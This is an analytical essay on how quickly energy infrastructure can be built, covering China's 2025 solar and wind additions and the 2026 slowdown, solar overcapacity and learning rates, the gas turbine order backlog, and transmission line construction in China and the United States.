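China added 315 GW of solar power and about 120 GW of wind power in 2025. No country had ever added so much generating capacity in a year, and China's coal boom never added more than about 100 GW in a year. Solar additions then fell by half in the first ten months of 2026, although Chinese factories could have made far more panels than they sold.

China's solar capacity grew 40,000-fold between 2009 and 2025, when it reached 1,200 GW, according to Yicai Global's *China's Solar Power Capacity Soars 40,000-Fold in 16 Years* (2026). This implies that China had about 30 MW in 2009 and that the total doubled about every 13 months on average. By the end of July 2026, China had more solar than coal capacity.

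### The rush of May 2025

The table gives new capacity as counted by the National Energy Administration (NEA), China's energy regulator. The solar figures for 2018 to 2024 are from SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026), and the 2025 figure is from TaiyangNews' *China Installed Over 315 GW AC New Solar PV Capacity In 2025*.

| Year | New solar | New wind |
|---|---|---|
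| 2018 | 44 GW | 21 GW |
| 2019 | 30 GW | 26 GW |
| 2020 | 48 GW | 72 GW |
| 2021 | 55 GW | 48 GW |
| 2022 | 87 GW | 38 GW |
| 2023 | 216 GW | 76 GW |
| 2024 | 277 GW | 80 GW |
| 2025 | 315 GW | 120 GW |
| January–October 2026 | 124 GW | about 70 GW |

The solar figure for 2026 is the nine-month total from *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026) plus the 12.9 GW reported for October in *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). Wind capacity rose from 640 GW at the end of 2025 (Mercom India, *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*) to 710 GW at the end of October 2026 (Xinhua, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026).

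Chinese solar farms used to get a fixed price for their electricity. In February 2025, the government announced that plants connected from June would have to sell at market prices, with a guaranteed price for only part of their output. Developers hurried to beat the deadline. They connected 45 GW in April, 93 GW in May and 14 GW in June, according to Patel's *Chart: Why China's solar boom is slowing down* (2026). The May additions averaged 3 GW a day and were more than twice what the United States installed in all of 2025.

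The 93 GW is the capacity of the solar plants that joined the grid that month. Crews had been working on many of them since the previous year, so the figure overstates how much was built in the month. Similarly, wind developers connected most of 2020's 72 GW in December, just before a subsidy ended. A better measure of China's solar pace is the average for January to October 2025, about 25 GW a month, based on pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025).

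Solar additions stayed low in the second half of 2025, apart from a year-end rush, and fell to 9 GW in March 2026 and 10 GW in April. They recovered only slightly, to 14 GW in July (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *China adds 14.1GW solar PV in July as renewables installations rebound*). If November and December match the same months of 2025, China will add about 186 GW of solar in 2026, 41% less than the year before. Wind additions have so far kept pace with 2025.

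### What the new plants deliver

China's official figures mostly count solar capacity in alternating current (AC), the form a plant sends to the grid. Panels produce direct current (DC), which inverters convert to AC. Because panels are cheap and rarely reach full power, developers install more panel capacity than the inverters can handle at noon. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from IEA PVPS, a solar research program linked to the IEA, puts the ratio of DC to AC capacity at 1.1 to 1.5 for most recent large plants.

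In DC terms, IEA PVPS estimates that China added 350 to 415 GW in 2025, and SolarPower Europe uses 382 GW. Most world totals are in DC, as is the American figure of 43 GW. Comparing them with China's official 315 GW understates China's additions by 10% to 24%.

To convert capacity into energy, we need a capacity factor for China's AC figures. Chinese solar plants generated 336 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. Averaging the totals at the start and end of each year, they had about 749 GW in 2024 and 1,043 GW in 2025, a difference of 294 GW. So the extra capacity ran at about

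$$\frac{336{,}000\ \text{GWh}}{294\ \text{GW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 13\%$$

The true capacity factor is probably closer to 12%, because the rush brought much of the 2025 capacity online by June. At 12%, the solar plants added in 2025 would generate about 330 TWh in a full year. The new wind farms would generate another 230 TWh at 22%, roughly the average for China's existing wind farms. Together they would generate 560 TWh a year, an average of 64 GW from 435 GW of nameplate capacity.

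China's electricity demand grew by about 5% in 2025, or roughly 500 TWh, and the wind and solar plants added that year could cover slightly more than that growth. Xinhua reported in October 2026 that renewables had provided nearly 90% of the growth in generation in the first nine months of the year. The NEA expects computing centers to use at least 100 TWh more each year until 2030, which is less than a fifth of what the wind and solar plants added in 2025 can generate annually.

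The 560 TWh is less impressive as a share of China's electricity supply, though, at a little over 5%, compared with nearly 14% for thermal power in 2006 and 15% for French reactors in 1981. It is about 400 kWh per person, well below Sweden's steady nuclear pace of 652 kWh. Wind now contributes more new energy than solar, because solar has slumped and wind hasn't. The 186 GW of solar that China added in the year to October 2026 would deliver about 195 TWh a year, and 120 GW of wind about 230 TWh.

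### How China built so quickly

Factories make solar panels, or modules, as finished, identical units. At about 600 watts each, the 620 GW of modules that China produced in 2025 would be around a billion panels. Crews bolt the panels to frames and wire them together, and hundreds of crews can work at once. A rooftop installation takes days and a large solar farm usually takes less than a year, compared with two years for a Chinese coal plant and more than five for a French reactor. A solar farm can also start selling power before the last rows are installed.

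Solar manufacturing has four main stages. Chemical plants purify silicon into polysilicon. Other factories melt the polysilicon and slice it into wafers, turn the wafers into cells, and assemble the cells into modules. Chinese companies expanded all four stages at the same time, mostly with machines made in China. A cell or module factory typically takes about a year to build, and a polysilicon plant takes one to two years.

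The quickest growth came in 2023, when world solar additions rose by 93%. Few industries of that size have ever nearly doubled their deliveries in a year. The increase took more than a year to prepare, because it depended on polysilicon plants that companies had started in 2021 and 2022, when polysilicon was scarce and expensive.

China has included "new energy" in its five-year plans since 1996, and REN21's *Case Study* (2026) credits planning, industrial policy and long-running subsidies for the build-out. Local governments competed for factories with cheap land, tax breaks and loans. Some paid for the buildings and rented them to manufacturers. City governments had financed coal plants in a similar way twenty years earlier.

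Beijing also promoted both large desert solar plants and rooftop systems. In late 2021 it began a first batch of about 97 GW of wind and solar "bases" in deserts and other empty land, and the same year it enrolled 676 counties in a rooftop solar program. Large plants accounted for 164 GW of the solar capacity added in 2025, and smaller ones, mostly on roofs, for 153 GW. (These add up to 317 GW because the industry association's total is slightly higher.) Rooftop systems could keep growing while desert plants waited for long-distance transmission lines.

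### More factories than customers

Chinese manufacturers have overbuilt more than once. *China's solar capacity surpasses coal, reshaping the nation's energy mix* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that just over a decade ago many small manufacturers were struggling to survive and even leading firms had heavy losses.

The current glut is much larger. IEA PVPS estimates that the world would have to install about 1,000 GW a year to keep existing factories busy. It installed 698 GW in 2025, so roughly 30% of factory capacity had no market. Module prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since early 2023, and manufacturers lost a combined $5 billion or slightly less from early 2024, according to company reports compiled by IEA PVPS. Reuters reported in 2025 that five of the largest firms had cut about 87,000 jobs in 2024, almost a third of their workforce.

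Companies also cut production in 2025, by 27% for polysilicon, 12% for wafers, 5% for cells and 1% for modules. They cut polysilicon the most, probably because they had large stocks to use up.

The world's factories could have supplied over 40% more solar capacity in 2025 than people installed. As with French reactors and Chinese coal plants, weak demand slowed growth while the industry could still have built more.

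### Solar's learning rate

Over the long run, the price of solar modules has fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production, depending on the period and the data. Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer used this pattern for forecasting in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, published in 2022. Their model is a version of the learning formula that works with yearly changes. If *c* is the cost and *x* is cumulative production, then

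$$\ln c_t - \ln c_{t-1} = -b\,(\ln x_t - \ln x_{t-1}) + \text{random error}$$

The errors add up, so the range of likely costs widens the further ahead the forecast extends. Researchers had tested this kind of forecast on more than 50 technologies by withholding the later data and checking how well the model predicted it.

Way et al. also examined 2,905 earlier projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. They concluded that a rapid switch to solar, wind and batteries would probably save the world trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels.

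It's less clear that the formula would work in a much faster build-out. Solar production has grown at a fairly steady rate, so "costs fall 20% with each doubling" and "costs fall about 8% a year" fit the past almost equally well. If production doubled every year for five years, the first rule would predict a 67% fall in cost and the second only 34%. Costs probably fall partly because companies learn by producing, as the first rule implies, and partly because of research and other things that take time, as the second implies.

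Recent prices are also a poor guide to costs. The world's solar capacity grew about 2.5-fold from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, or 1.3 doublings. At the long-run learning rate, costs should have fallen by 25% to 31%, but Chinese module prices fell by more than 60%. Prices fell further partly because the polysilicon shortage ended and partly because manufacturers sold at a loss, which can't continue.

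Solar panels keep getting cheaper, while French and American reactors got more expensive. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) offers an explanation. It sorts energy technologies by how complex the design is and how much builders have to adapt it to each site or customer. Solar modules are simple and standardized, nuclear plants are complex and need a lot of adaptation, and wind turbines fall in between.

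Makers of a simple, standard product can try a change, see the result within weeks and copy it across every production line, while builders of a large plant wait years and may never build the same design again. Complex designs also have many parts that depend on each other, so improving one can mean redesigning several others. The scheme fits the French evidence well, since costs fell when the same builder repeated the same model. It also suggests that moving work from the site to a factory can change a technology's learning rate.

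The same reasoning applies within a solar farm. The China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA) estimates that modules made up about 47% of the cost of a large Chinese solar plant in 2022 and 39% in 2023. By late 2024, modules cost around 0.7 yuan per watt, roughly a quarter of a plant's total cost of about 2.9 yuan per watt. The rest goes to inverters, frames, cables, land, labor, grid connection and finance. A further 20% drop in module prices would reduce the cost of the plant by only about 5% if nothing else got cheaper.

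Some of the other parts are getting cheaper too. The European Commission's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) reports that world spending on solar fell by 11.5% in 2025 while new capacity rose by over 15%. Spending per watt therefore fell by about 23%. But land, labor and grid connections vary from site to site, and Malhotra and Schmidt's argument implies that their costs will fall more slowly.

### Is solar still growing exponentially?

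A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by about the same percentage every year. The world totals from IEA PVPS, in DC, have come fairly close:

| Year | Added | Change in additions | Total at year end | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 GW | – | 41 GW | – |
| 2015 | 51 GW | 28% | 231 GW | 28% |
| 2018 | 109 GW | 6% | 520 GW | 27% |
| 2019 | 114 GW | 5% | 634 GW | 22% |
| 2020 | 146 GW | 28% | 780 GW | 23% |
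| 2021 | 173 GW | 18% | 953 GW | 22% |
| 2022 | 242 GW | 40% | 1,202 GW | 26% |
| 2023 | 465 GW | 93% | 1,674 GW | 39% |
| 2024 | 602 GW | 28% | 2,276 GW | 36% |
| 2025 | 698 GW | 16% | 2,974 GW | 31% |

From 2013 to 2025, the total grew 22% to 39% every year and doubled about every 2.7 years. For the total to grow another 31% in 2026, the world would have to add over 900 GW.

In June 2026, SolarPower Europe forecast that the world would add 612 GW of solar capacity that year, 8% less than its figure of 664 GW for 2025 and the first fall in over two decades. That forecast now looks too high. SolarPower Europe assumed that Chinese additions would fall by 24% and that additions elsewhere would grow by about 40 GW. If Chinese additions fall by 41% instead, the world total will be closer to 550 GW, and the world's solar capacity will grow by about 19%, its slowest rate since at least 2010.

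One weak year doesn't prove that exponential growth is over, because additions also barely rose in 2018 and 2019, after China cut its subsidies, and growth then sped up again. Forecasters have also underestimated solar for most of its history. Still, SolarPower Europe expects 6,600 GW of solar worldwide by 2030, which implies growth of 18% a year, or a doubling time of just over four years. China's target is 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Meeting it would take about 190 GW a year, less than half the pace of 2025, although China has often beaten its solar targets.

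Solar is still adding a great deal of energy, although its annual percentage growth has slowed. But anyone who extends the growth of 2013 to 2025 in an AI scenario has to explain who will buy the panels.

### Pakistan's import boom

Pakistan expanded solar power very quickly without a national building program. From 2023, households, farmers and factories bought very large numbers of cheap Chinese panels because grid electricity had become expensive and was often unreliable. The government helped a little by exempting panels from import taxes and letting owners sell spare power to the grid.

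Pakistan added an estimated 15.8 GW of solar capacity in 2025 and had 52.2 GW by the end of the year, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026). Nearly all of it was on roofs and at businesses or farms. Official statistics miss most of these systems, so the estimates rely partly on import data and may include panels still in warehouses.

IEA PVPS calculates that Pakistan's panels could supply around 28% of its electricity demand in 2026. The panels added in 2025 would account for about 30% of that, or 8.5% of national demand. This is an upper estimate, since it assumes that the panels are well placed and none of their output is wasted. Even if the true figure is half as large, it is close to China's share for wind and solar combined.

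Pakistan could add solar power this fast because it imported its panels and didn't have to build any factories. Its purchases were about 2% of the world market in a year when manufacturers badly needed customers. Buyers also decided for themselves whether to put panels on their roofs, without waiting for a utility or a ministry. The world as a whole has to manufacture the panels it uses, but Pakistan's experience is good evidence that buyers can install them very quickly once they are cheap and the alternative is bad.

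### What limits growth now

The main problem in China is that solar farms in the same region generate power at the same time. As more open, the extra midday supply pushes down the price they receive. In the coal province of Shanxi, the midday price for solar power has fallen to 32% of the benchmark price for coal power, far below what most projects need to break even, according to Tao Ye, a government energy researcher quoted by Yicai. In auctions for guaranteed prices, the average price was more than 14% below the benchmark. Tao also blames crowded grids, higher land taxes and cautious banks.

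Europe has the same problem. Electricity prices there were negative for 3.4% of hours in 2025, up from under 0.5% in 2022. SolarPower Europe reports that Spanish solar farms earned only 18% of the average market price for their power in May.

Grid operators also order plants to reduce their output when lines are full or demand is low, a practice called curtailment. China wasted so much wind and solar power in the first half of 2026 because of curtailment. New lines from the deserts to the coastal cities would help, but they take years to build. IEA PVPS attributes part of the 2025 decline in US solar to slow grid connections and shortages of electrical equipment.

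Fishman, an energy consultant whom Patel interviewed, thinks weak demand only partly explains China's slump, because developers and banks are still working out how to finance projects without a guaranteed price. If he's right, part of the slump is temporary. Low midday prices will last longer, because every new solar farm pushes them lower unless someone stores the power or finds a use for it at noon.

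Batteries are now growing faster than solar. China had 167 GW of batteries and other new kinds of storage at the end of September 2026, 63% more than a year earlier, according to the National Energy Administration. China therefore added about 65 GW over the year. This storage could hold 435 GWh, enough to run at full power for 2.6 hours, up from about 2.3 hours a year earlier.

China's solar plants produce nearly 3,800 GWh on an average day, so the batteries can hold only about a ninth of a day's output. The government's target for 2030 is 300 GW of storage that can discharge at full power for about three hours on average, or 900 GWh. At the recent pace, China would reach 300 GW by the end of 2028, but 900 GWh is less than a quarter of the solar plants' current daily output.

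## Gas turbines in the 2000 boom and the backlog since 2024

Chinese solar companies can make more panels than they can sell, while makers of large gas turbines cannot keep up with demand. GE Vernova, the largest of them, is now taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Yet American developers opened 57 GW of gas plants in 2002 alone, with turbines from GE and the same few rivals that dominate the market today.

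### What a gas turbine is and why few companies can make one

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. A compressor squeezes air to about 20 times atmospheric pressure, burning natural gas heats it, and the hot gas spins rows of blades on a shaft that drives the compressor and a generator. Heavy-duty turbines are the large models that power stations use. The biggest weigh more than 400 tonnes and produce over 500 MW.

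The exhaust is still hot enough to boil water, so a combined-cycle plant uses it to run a steam turbine as well. If the gas turbine turns 42% of the fuel's energy into electricity and the steam turbine turns 36% of the rest into electricity, the plant's efficiency is

$$0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.36 \approx 0.63$$

The steam turbine therefore adds about 50% to the gas turbine's output without burning more fuel. Simple-cycle plants have no steam turbine, which makes them cheaper and quicker to build. But they use more gas per unit of electricity, so most run only when demand is high.

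The blades are the hardest part to make. In the newest turbines the gas reaches about 1,600°C, well above the melting point of the nickel alloy in the blades. Ordinary metal is made of many small crystals, and under heat and load it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Foundries avoid this by growing each of the most exposed blades as a single crystal. They pour molten alloy into a ceramic mold and draw the mold slowly out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from one end. A narrow spiral passage near the bottom lets only one crystal through, which then grows to fill the mold. A ceramic core inside the mold leaves channels for cooling air. Other specialists then coat the blade with a thin ceramic layer, which keeps the metal 100°C or more cooler.

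Two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, cast a large share of these blades, and they also supply jet engine makers. The rotor is also difficult to make. Few forges can produce the large steel or nickel-alloy forgings for its discs, and a hidden flaw could make a disc burst at 3,000 revolutions a minute. A new foundry or forge must also show that its parts are sound before a turbine maker will use them, which can take years.

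### The American boom and bust

In 1992, Congress made it easier for independent companies to build power plants and sell wholesale electricity. In 1996, federal regulators ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to competitors. Natural gas was cheap, at about $2 per million British thermal units for most of the 1990s, and a combined-cycle plant took only two or three years to build. For a few hours in June 1998, wholesale power in the Midwest sold for thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour, compared with a normal price of around $30.

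Developers rushed to build "merchant" plants, which had no guaranteed customers and sold power at market prices. Some developers, such as Calpine, ordered turbines in bulk before they had sites for them. The United States added roughly 25 GW of gas capacity in 2000 and 40 GW in 2001. Additions peaked at 57 GW in 2002, by EIA's count, having grown by about 50% a year since 2000. They then fell to just under 50 GW in 2003 and about 20 GW in 2004.

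The 57 GW increased American generating capacity by about 7%. American combined-cycle plants had an average capacity factor of only 35% in 2005. At that rate, 57 GW would generate 175 TWh a year, or 4.5% of the country's supply in 2002. If the plants had run at 85%, which is technically possible for most of them, the share would have been 11%, not far below the 14% in China's peak year and the 15% in France's.

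Demand fell far short of all this new power. American generation rose by only about 4% from 2000 to 2004. The price of gas more than doubled, and Enron's collapse in December 2001 frightened the banks that had financed merchant plants. Developers canceled turbine orders or put finished turbines into storage. NRG and Mirant, two of the largest merchant companies, went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. GE's deliveries of large turbines fell by more than half between 2002 and 2004.

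Manufacturers went through a second slump in the 2010s. GE bought the power business of its French competitor Alstom in 2015, shortly before demand fell. In November 2017, Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make around 400 large turbines a year and that customers would buy about 110. It announced 6,900 job cuts that month, and GE announced 12,000 in its power business a few weeks later. In 2018 GE wrote off $22 billion, mostly because the power business was worth much less than it had paid. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) notes that overcapacity dominated the industry for most of the past decade, and the people now deciding whether to build turbine factories have spent much of their careers closing them.

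### The backlog in 2026

Most of the growth in GE Vernova's backlog is recent. The company, which General Electric spun off in 2024, reports that it had 55 GW of turbines under contract in mid-2025. A year later it had 116 GW, and it expects at least 130 GW by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

More than half of the 116 GW consists of slot reservations, in which a customer pays to hold a place in the production schedule and can later turn it into a firm order. *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026) breaks down the total. The table compares it with figures for the other two large makers from Utility Dive and from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026).

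| Maker | Under contract, mid-2026 | Yearly output | Expansion plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW of orders, 63 GW of reservations | 20 GW, from the third quarter of 2026 | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of orders | 15–16 GW | From 35 to 50 large turbines in 2027, and from 80 to 100 medium ones by 2028 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 32–35 GW of orders | – | Double the 2024 capacity |

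Jaffe gives both figures for Mitsubishi, up from 23 GW in 2025. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy expected 90 to 100 GW of orders and reservations combined by the end of September. The company had already sold its production slots up to fiscal 2028, and those for 2029 and 2030 were selling quickly.

Data centers account for only part of the demand for gas turbines. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova has about 100 gas equipment customers in 25 countries and that a fifth of these customers are data center operators. Siemens Energy puts the baseline world market at 70 to 80 GW a year, driven by countries switching from coal to gas, and expects AI to help raise it to 110 to 120 GW.

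Prices have risen steeply. GE Vernova expects its average equipment price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, though equipment is only part of the cost of a plant. In 2025 the chief executive of NextEra, an American power company, said that a combined-cycle plant like the one it built for $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost $2,400 per kilowatt.

### Queue time and build time

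A long wait for a turbine doesn't mean that turbines take long to make. If a factory works through its orders in turn, a new customer's total wait is

$$\text{total wait} = \frac{\text{backlog}}{\text{yearly output}} = \frac{116\ \text{GW}}{20\ \text{GW a year}} = 5.8\ \text{years}$$

If a turbine takes a year to build, GE Vernova would have about 20 GW in production at any time, and the other 96 GW would exist only as contracts. A new order would then wait 4.8 years (96 divided by 20) before its one-year build began. If customers had ordered only 20 GW, there would be no queue, even though the factory would work at the same speed.

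If GE Vernova's output rose steadily from 20 to 40 GW a year over three years, the company would deliver 90 GW in that time and the remaining 26 GW of its backlog in another eight months. Clearing the backlog would take just under 3.7 years, compared with 5.8 years at a constant 20 GW a year. Under the company's actual plan, with output rising steadily between the announced targets, it would deliver about 113 GW by the end of 2030 and finish the current backlog in early 2031. This is consistent with the delivery date Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*.

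Later customers might not benefit from the doubling. GE Vernova signed 52 GW of new contracts in the first nine months of 2026, or about 69 GW a year. If that pace continued for three years while output doubled, the backlog would reach about 234 GW. With output at 40 GW a year, a new customer would again wait 5.8 years.

The formula is only a rough guide to an individual buyer's wait. Siemens Energy's 69 GW of orders is about four and a half years of output, but the company quotes lead times of three years or more. Its output is growing, and some customers have probably asked for later delivery because their sites won't be ready. S&P Global reports that customers are also paying a premium for faster delivery, and that Siemens Energy thinks they currently care more about speed than efficiency. These premiums mostly change who gets a turbine first, since the number of turbines stays the same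 until a manufacturer expands a factory.

This matters for AI scenarios because a model of how fast an economy could grow may include build times but not queues. Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy that can expand its turbine factories along with everything else, but it would badly mislead someone trying to power a data center in 2028.

### Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells

One alternative for buyers who can't wait is the aeroderivative turbine, a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. Most produce 30 to 60 MW, and crews can install them in months. GE Vernova took orders for 61 in the second quarter of 2026, which would be roughly 2 to 3 GW. Aeroderivative turbines are less efficient than combined-cycle plants, and their blades come from the same kind of foundries, so they relieve the shortage less than one might expect from the number of orders.

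Reciprocating engines, which use pistons like the engines in trucks and ships, avoid the blade problem. They usually produce 2 to 20 MW each, so a gigawatt takes about 50 to 500 of them. Caterpillar, one of the main makers, said in late 2025 that it would roughly double its capacity to make large engines by 2030. Many of these engines go to data centers as backup generators, which seldom run.

Fuel cells convert gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. Bloom Energy, the leading supplier to data centers, said in 2025 that it would raise its production capacity from 1 GW to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Even then, its capacity would be only a tenth of GE Vernova's output.

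New companies are also entering the market. Boom Supersonic, a start-up developing a passenger jet, announced in December 2025 that it would sell a 42 MW turbine based on its engine and aimed to make 4 GW a year by 2030. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility, which spent about six years developing a large turbine, has overtaken Siemens Energy in number of US gas turbine orders, according to a ServerNews headline. Doosan's example suggests that a new maker can enter the market, but not quickly enough to help a buyer who needs power in two years.

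### Could money end the shortage?

One view is that the shortage is a physical limit for the rest of the decade. Prices have risen sharply and customers are waiting five years, yet GE Vernova plans to raise output only from 20 to 30 GW between 2026 and 2030, or about 11% a year. If the company could easily make more at these prices, it would be giving up a lot of sales. Blade foundries, forges and skilled machinists are hard to add quickly, and turbine makers share some of them with the aircraft industry.

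The other view is that manufacturers could expand much faster but don't trust the demand to last. Their spending supports this, since neither GE Vernova nor Siemens Energy is short of money for factories. *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GE Vernova has doubled its share buyback program to $20 billion and expects $16 billion to $17 billion of free cash flow in 2026. By comparison, the expansion of its main American turbine factory, in Greenville, South Carolina, costs $160 million, according to Industrial Info Resources. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy had €8.8 billion of free cash flow before tax in its latest fiscal year, and trend.at's *Siemens Energy beglückt Aktionäre mit Dividendensprung* (2026) reports plans for up to €9 billion of buybacks by 2030.

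Their executives also sound cautious. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors in July that more than half of 2031 was under contract but that he needed more time before discussing 2032. An analyst at BNP Paribas said whether the company expands to 30 GW will depend on firm orders. Mitsubishi's finance chief said doubling capacity didn't mean the company would immediately try to book twice as many orders. Orders may already be slowing. Changes in GE Vernova's backlog imply that it signed about 12 GW of contracts in the third quarter of 2026, down from 20 GW in the second. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* also describes the company's orders as strong but slower.

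Manufacturers can expand fairly quickly once they decide to. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its existing factories by the middle of 2026 and expected to have 400 by the end of the year. It says much of the capacity it needs to reach its 2030 target of 30 GW will also fit in those factories. Siemens Energy has raised its capacity for medium turbines from roughly 50 a year to 80 since 2025, a 60% increase in less than two years. Expansion plans have also grown as orders have increased. In December 2025 GE Vernova was aiming for 24 GW in 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*, and by July 2026 it had added the 2030 target.

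The industry's history also shows that a larger industry is physically possible. Even if all the American gas plants that opened in 2002 had been combined-cycle, with a third of their power coming from steam, their gas turbines would have had a capacity of 38 GW. That is slightly more than GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together now make in a year for the whole world, though factories had delivered some of the turbines in the 2002 plants in earlier years. In 2017, Siemens estimated that the industry could make 400 large turbines a year. If those averaged 300 MW, they would come to 120 GW, the top of the range that Siemens Energy now expects the world to need. The industry has since closed or converted much of that manufacturing capacity.

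Physical limits will probably constrain turbine output for the next two or three years, because blade foundries take time to build even with an unlimited budget. After that, output seems to depend more on how much manufacturers choose to expand. Judging by Siemens Energy's recent expansion and Mitsubishi's plan, a manufacturer with guaranteed sales could plausibly double its output in about three years. Doubling in one year would be much harder, since every supplier of castings and forgings would have to double its output too.

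AI companies could easily afford this. At $2,400 per kilowatt, a 1 GW gas plant costs $2.4 billion, while the prices in EPRI's paper imply about $37 billion for 1 GW of AI data centers. Doubling the power plant's price would raise the combined cost by only about 6%. But higher bids for existing slots won't necessarily produce more turbines. With so few competitors, manufacturers can earn more from scarcity than from building new factories, without risking another bust. Buyers would have more effect if they paid for new factories and foundries directly, or signed contracts that they couldn't cancel if the AI boom ended.

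## Transmission lines in China and the United States

A power plant adds to the electricity supply only if lines can carry its output to customers. When the lines are full, grid operators reduce output from cheap, distant plants and run more expensive ones near customers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) estimates that this congestion cost Americans $12 billion in 2024. China has built far more long-distance lines than any other country, yet it still wasted large amounts of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026.

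### Why distant plants need so much line

Long lines run at high voltage because it reduces losses. If a line with resistance *R* carries power *P* at voltage *V*, it loses about

$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 R$$

so doubling the voltage cuts the loss by three quarters. American statistics on high-voltage lines usually start at 345 kilovolts (kV). In China, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines are those above 800 kV DC or 1,000 kV AC. Higher voltages also let a line carry more power. American Electric Power's *A Legacy of Innovation* says that one 765 kV circuit, the highest voltage in the United States, carries up to six times as much as a 345 kV line.

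Lines meet at substations, where transformers raise or lower the voltage and switchgear, mainly large circuit breakers, disconnects equipment that fails. A transformer is a pair of wire coils around a steel core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages. DC lines also need an expensive converter station at each end, but they lose less power over long distances than AC lines.

A line has to be large enough for a plant's highest output, even if the plant rarely reaches it. The amount of line needed to deliver one average gigawatt is therefore

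$$\frac{\text{distance}}{\text{capacity factor}}$$

in gigawatt-kilometers (one gigawatt of line capacity over one kilometer). A solar farm 1,000 km away with a capacity factor of 12% needs about 8,300 gigawatt-kilometers. A reactor 100 km away that runs at 90% needs 110, or 75 times less.

Planners can reduce the difference by connecting several kinds of plant to the same line. The line from Hami, in the Xinjiang desert, to Chongqing can carry 8 GW and is supplied by about 7 GW of wind, 3 GW of solar and 4 GW of coal plants. Its designers expected it to deliver 36 TWh a year, an average of 4.1 GW, or 51% of its capacity. The coal plants help keep the line in use when there is little wind or sun.

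### China's ultra-high-voltage lines

China put UHV lines in its state plans in 2006 and opened the first in 2009, as Rethink Research reports. These are some of the main ones:

| Opened | Line | Voltage | Length | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Southeast Shanxi–Jingmen | 1,000 kV AC | 640 km | 5 GW, after a 2011 upgrade |
| 2010 | Xiangjiaba–Shanghai | 800 kV DC | 1,900 km | 6.4 GW |
| 2014 | Hami–Zhengzhou | 800 kV DC | 2,200 km | 8 GW |
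| 2019 | Changji–Guquan | 1,100 kV DC | 3,300 km | 12 GW |
| 2025 | Hami–Chongqing | 800 kV DC | 2,260 km | 8 GW |

By the end of 2025 China had 46 ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines totaling more than 62,000 km, according to Global Transmission Report's *China completes 46 UHV projects with 62,000-plus km lines by 2025*. Rethink Research earlier counted 35 lines and 34,500 km. Eleven more lines can hardly account for the whole difference, so the larger figure probably counts both circuits of double-circuit lines.

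State Grid, the company that runs most of China's network, opened more than 18,000 km of ultra-high-voltage (UHV) line between the start of 2021 and August 2025, or about 3,900 km a year (GMT8 Press, 2025). China added 47,529 km of line at 220 kV or more in 2025, 41% more than the year before. It spent 639.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion) on its grid that year, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2025, China's investment in power grid construction projects increased by 5.1%* (2026).

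State Grid plans to invest $574 billion between 2026 and 2030 (Yicai Global's *China's State Grid to Invest Record USD574 Billion Over Next Five Years* (2026)), about 40% more than the 2.85 trillion yuan that China Daily reports for the previous five years. Fifteen more ultra-high voltage lines should help raise the capacity for moving power between provinces by 35% by 2030 (Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra-high voltage transmission lines by 2030* (2026)). That capacity started at 370 GW, so China would add about 130 GW.

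A 35% increase over five years is 6% a year, which doubles capacity in about 12 years. China's wind and solar capacity grew by 34% in the year to November 2025 alone, according to S&P Global. Solar growth has since slowed, and rooftop panels need few long lines. But even China, which builds more transmission than any other country, plans to expand it much more slowly than it has been expanding generation.

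### American lines since the 1960s

The United States built about 8,000 miles of transmission line a year in the 1960s and early 1970s, compared with about 3,000 now, according to Ansolabehere, Beckfield and colleagues (2024), in *Crossed Wires*. The other figures in this table cover only lines of 345 kV or more:

| Period | Miles per year |
|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 380 (net) |
| 2010–2014 | 1,700 |
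| 2013 alone | nearly 4,000 |
| 2015–2019 | 925 |
| 2020–2023 | about 450 |
| 2024 | 888 |
| January–November 2025 | 373 (eleven-month total) |

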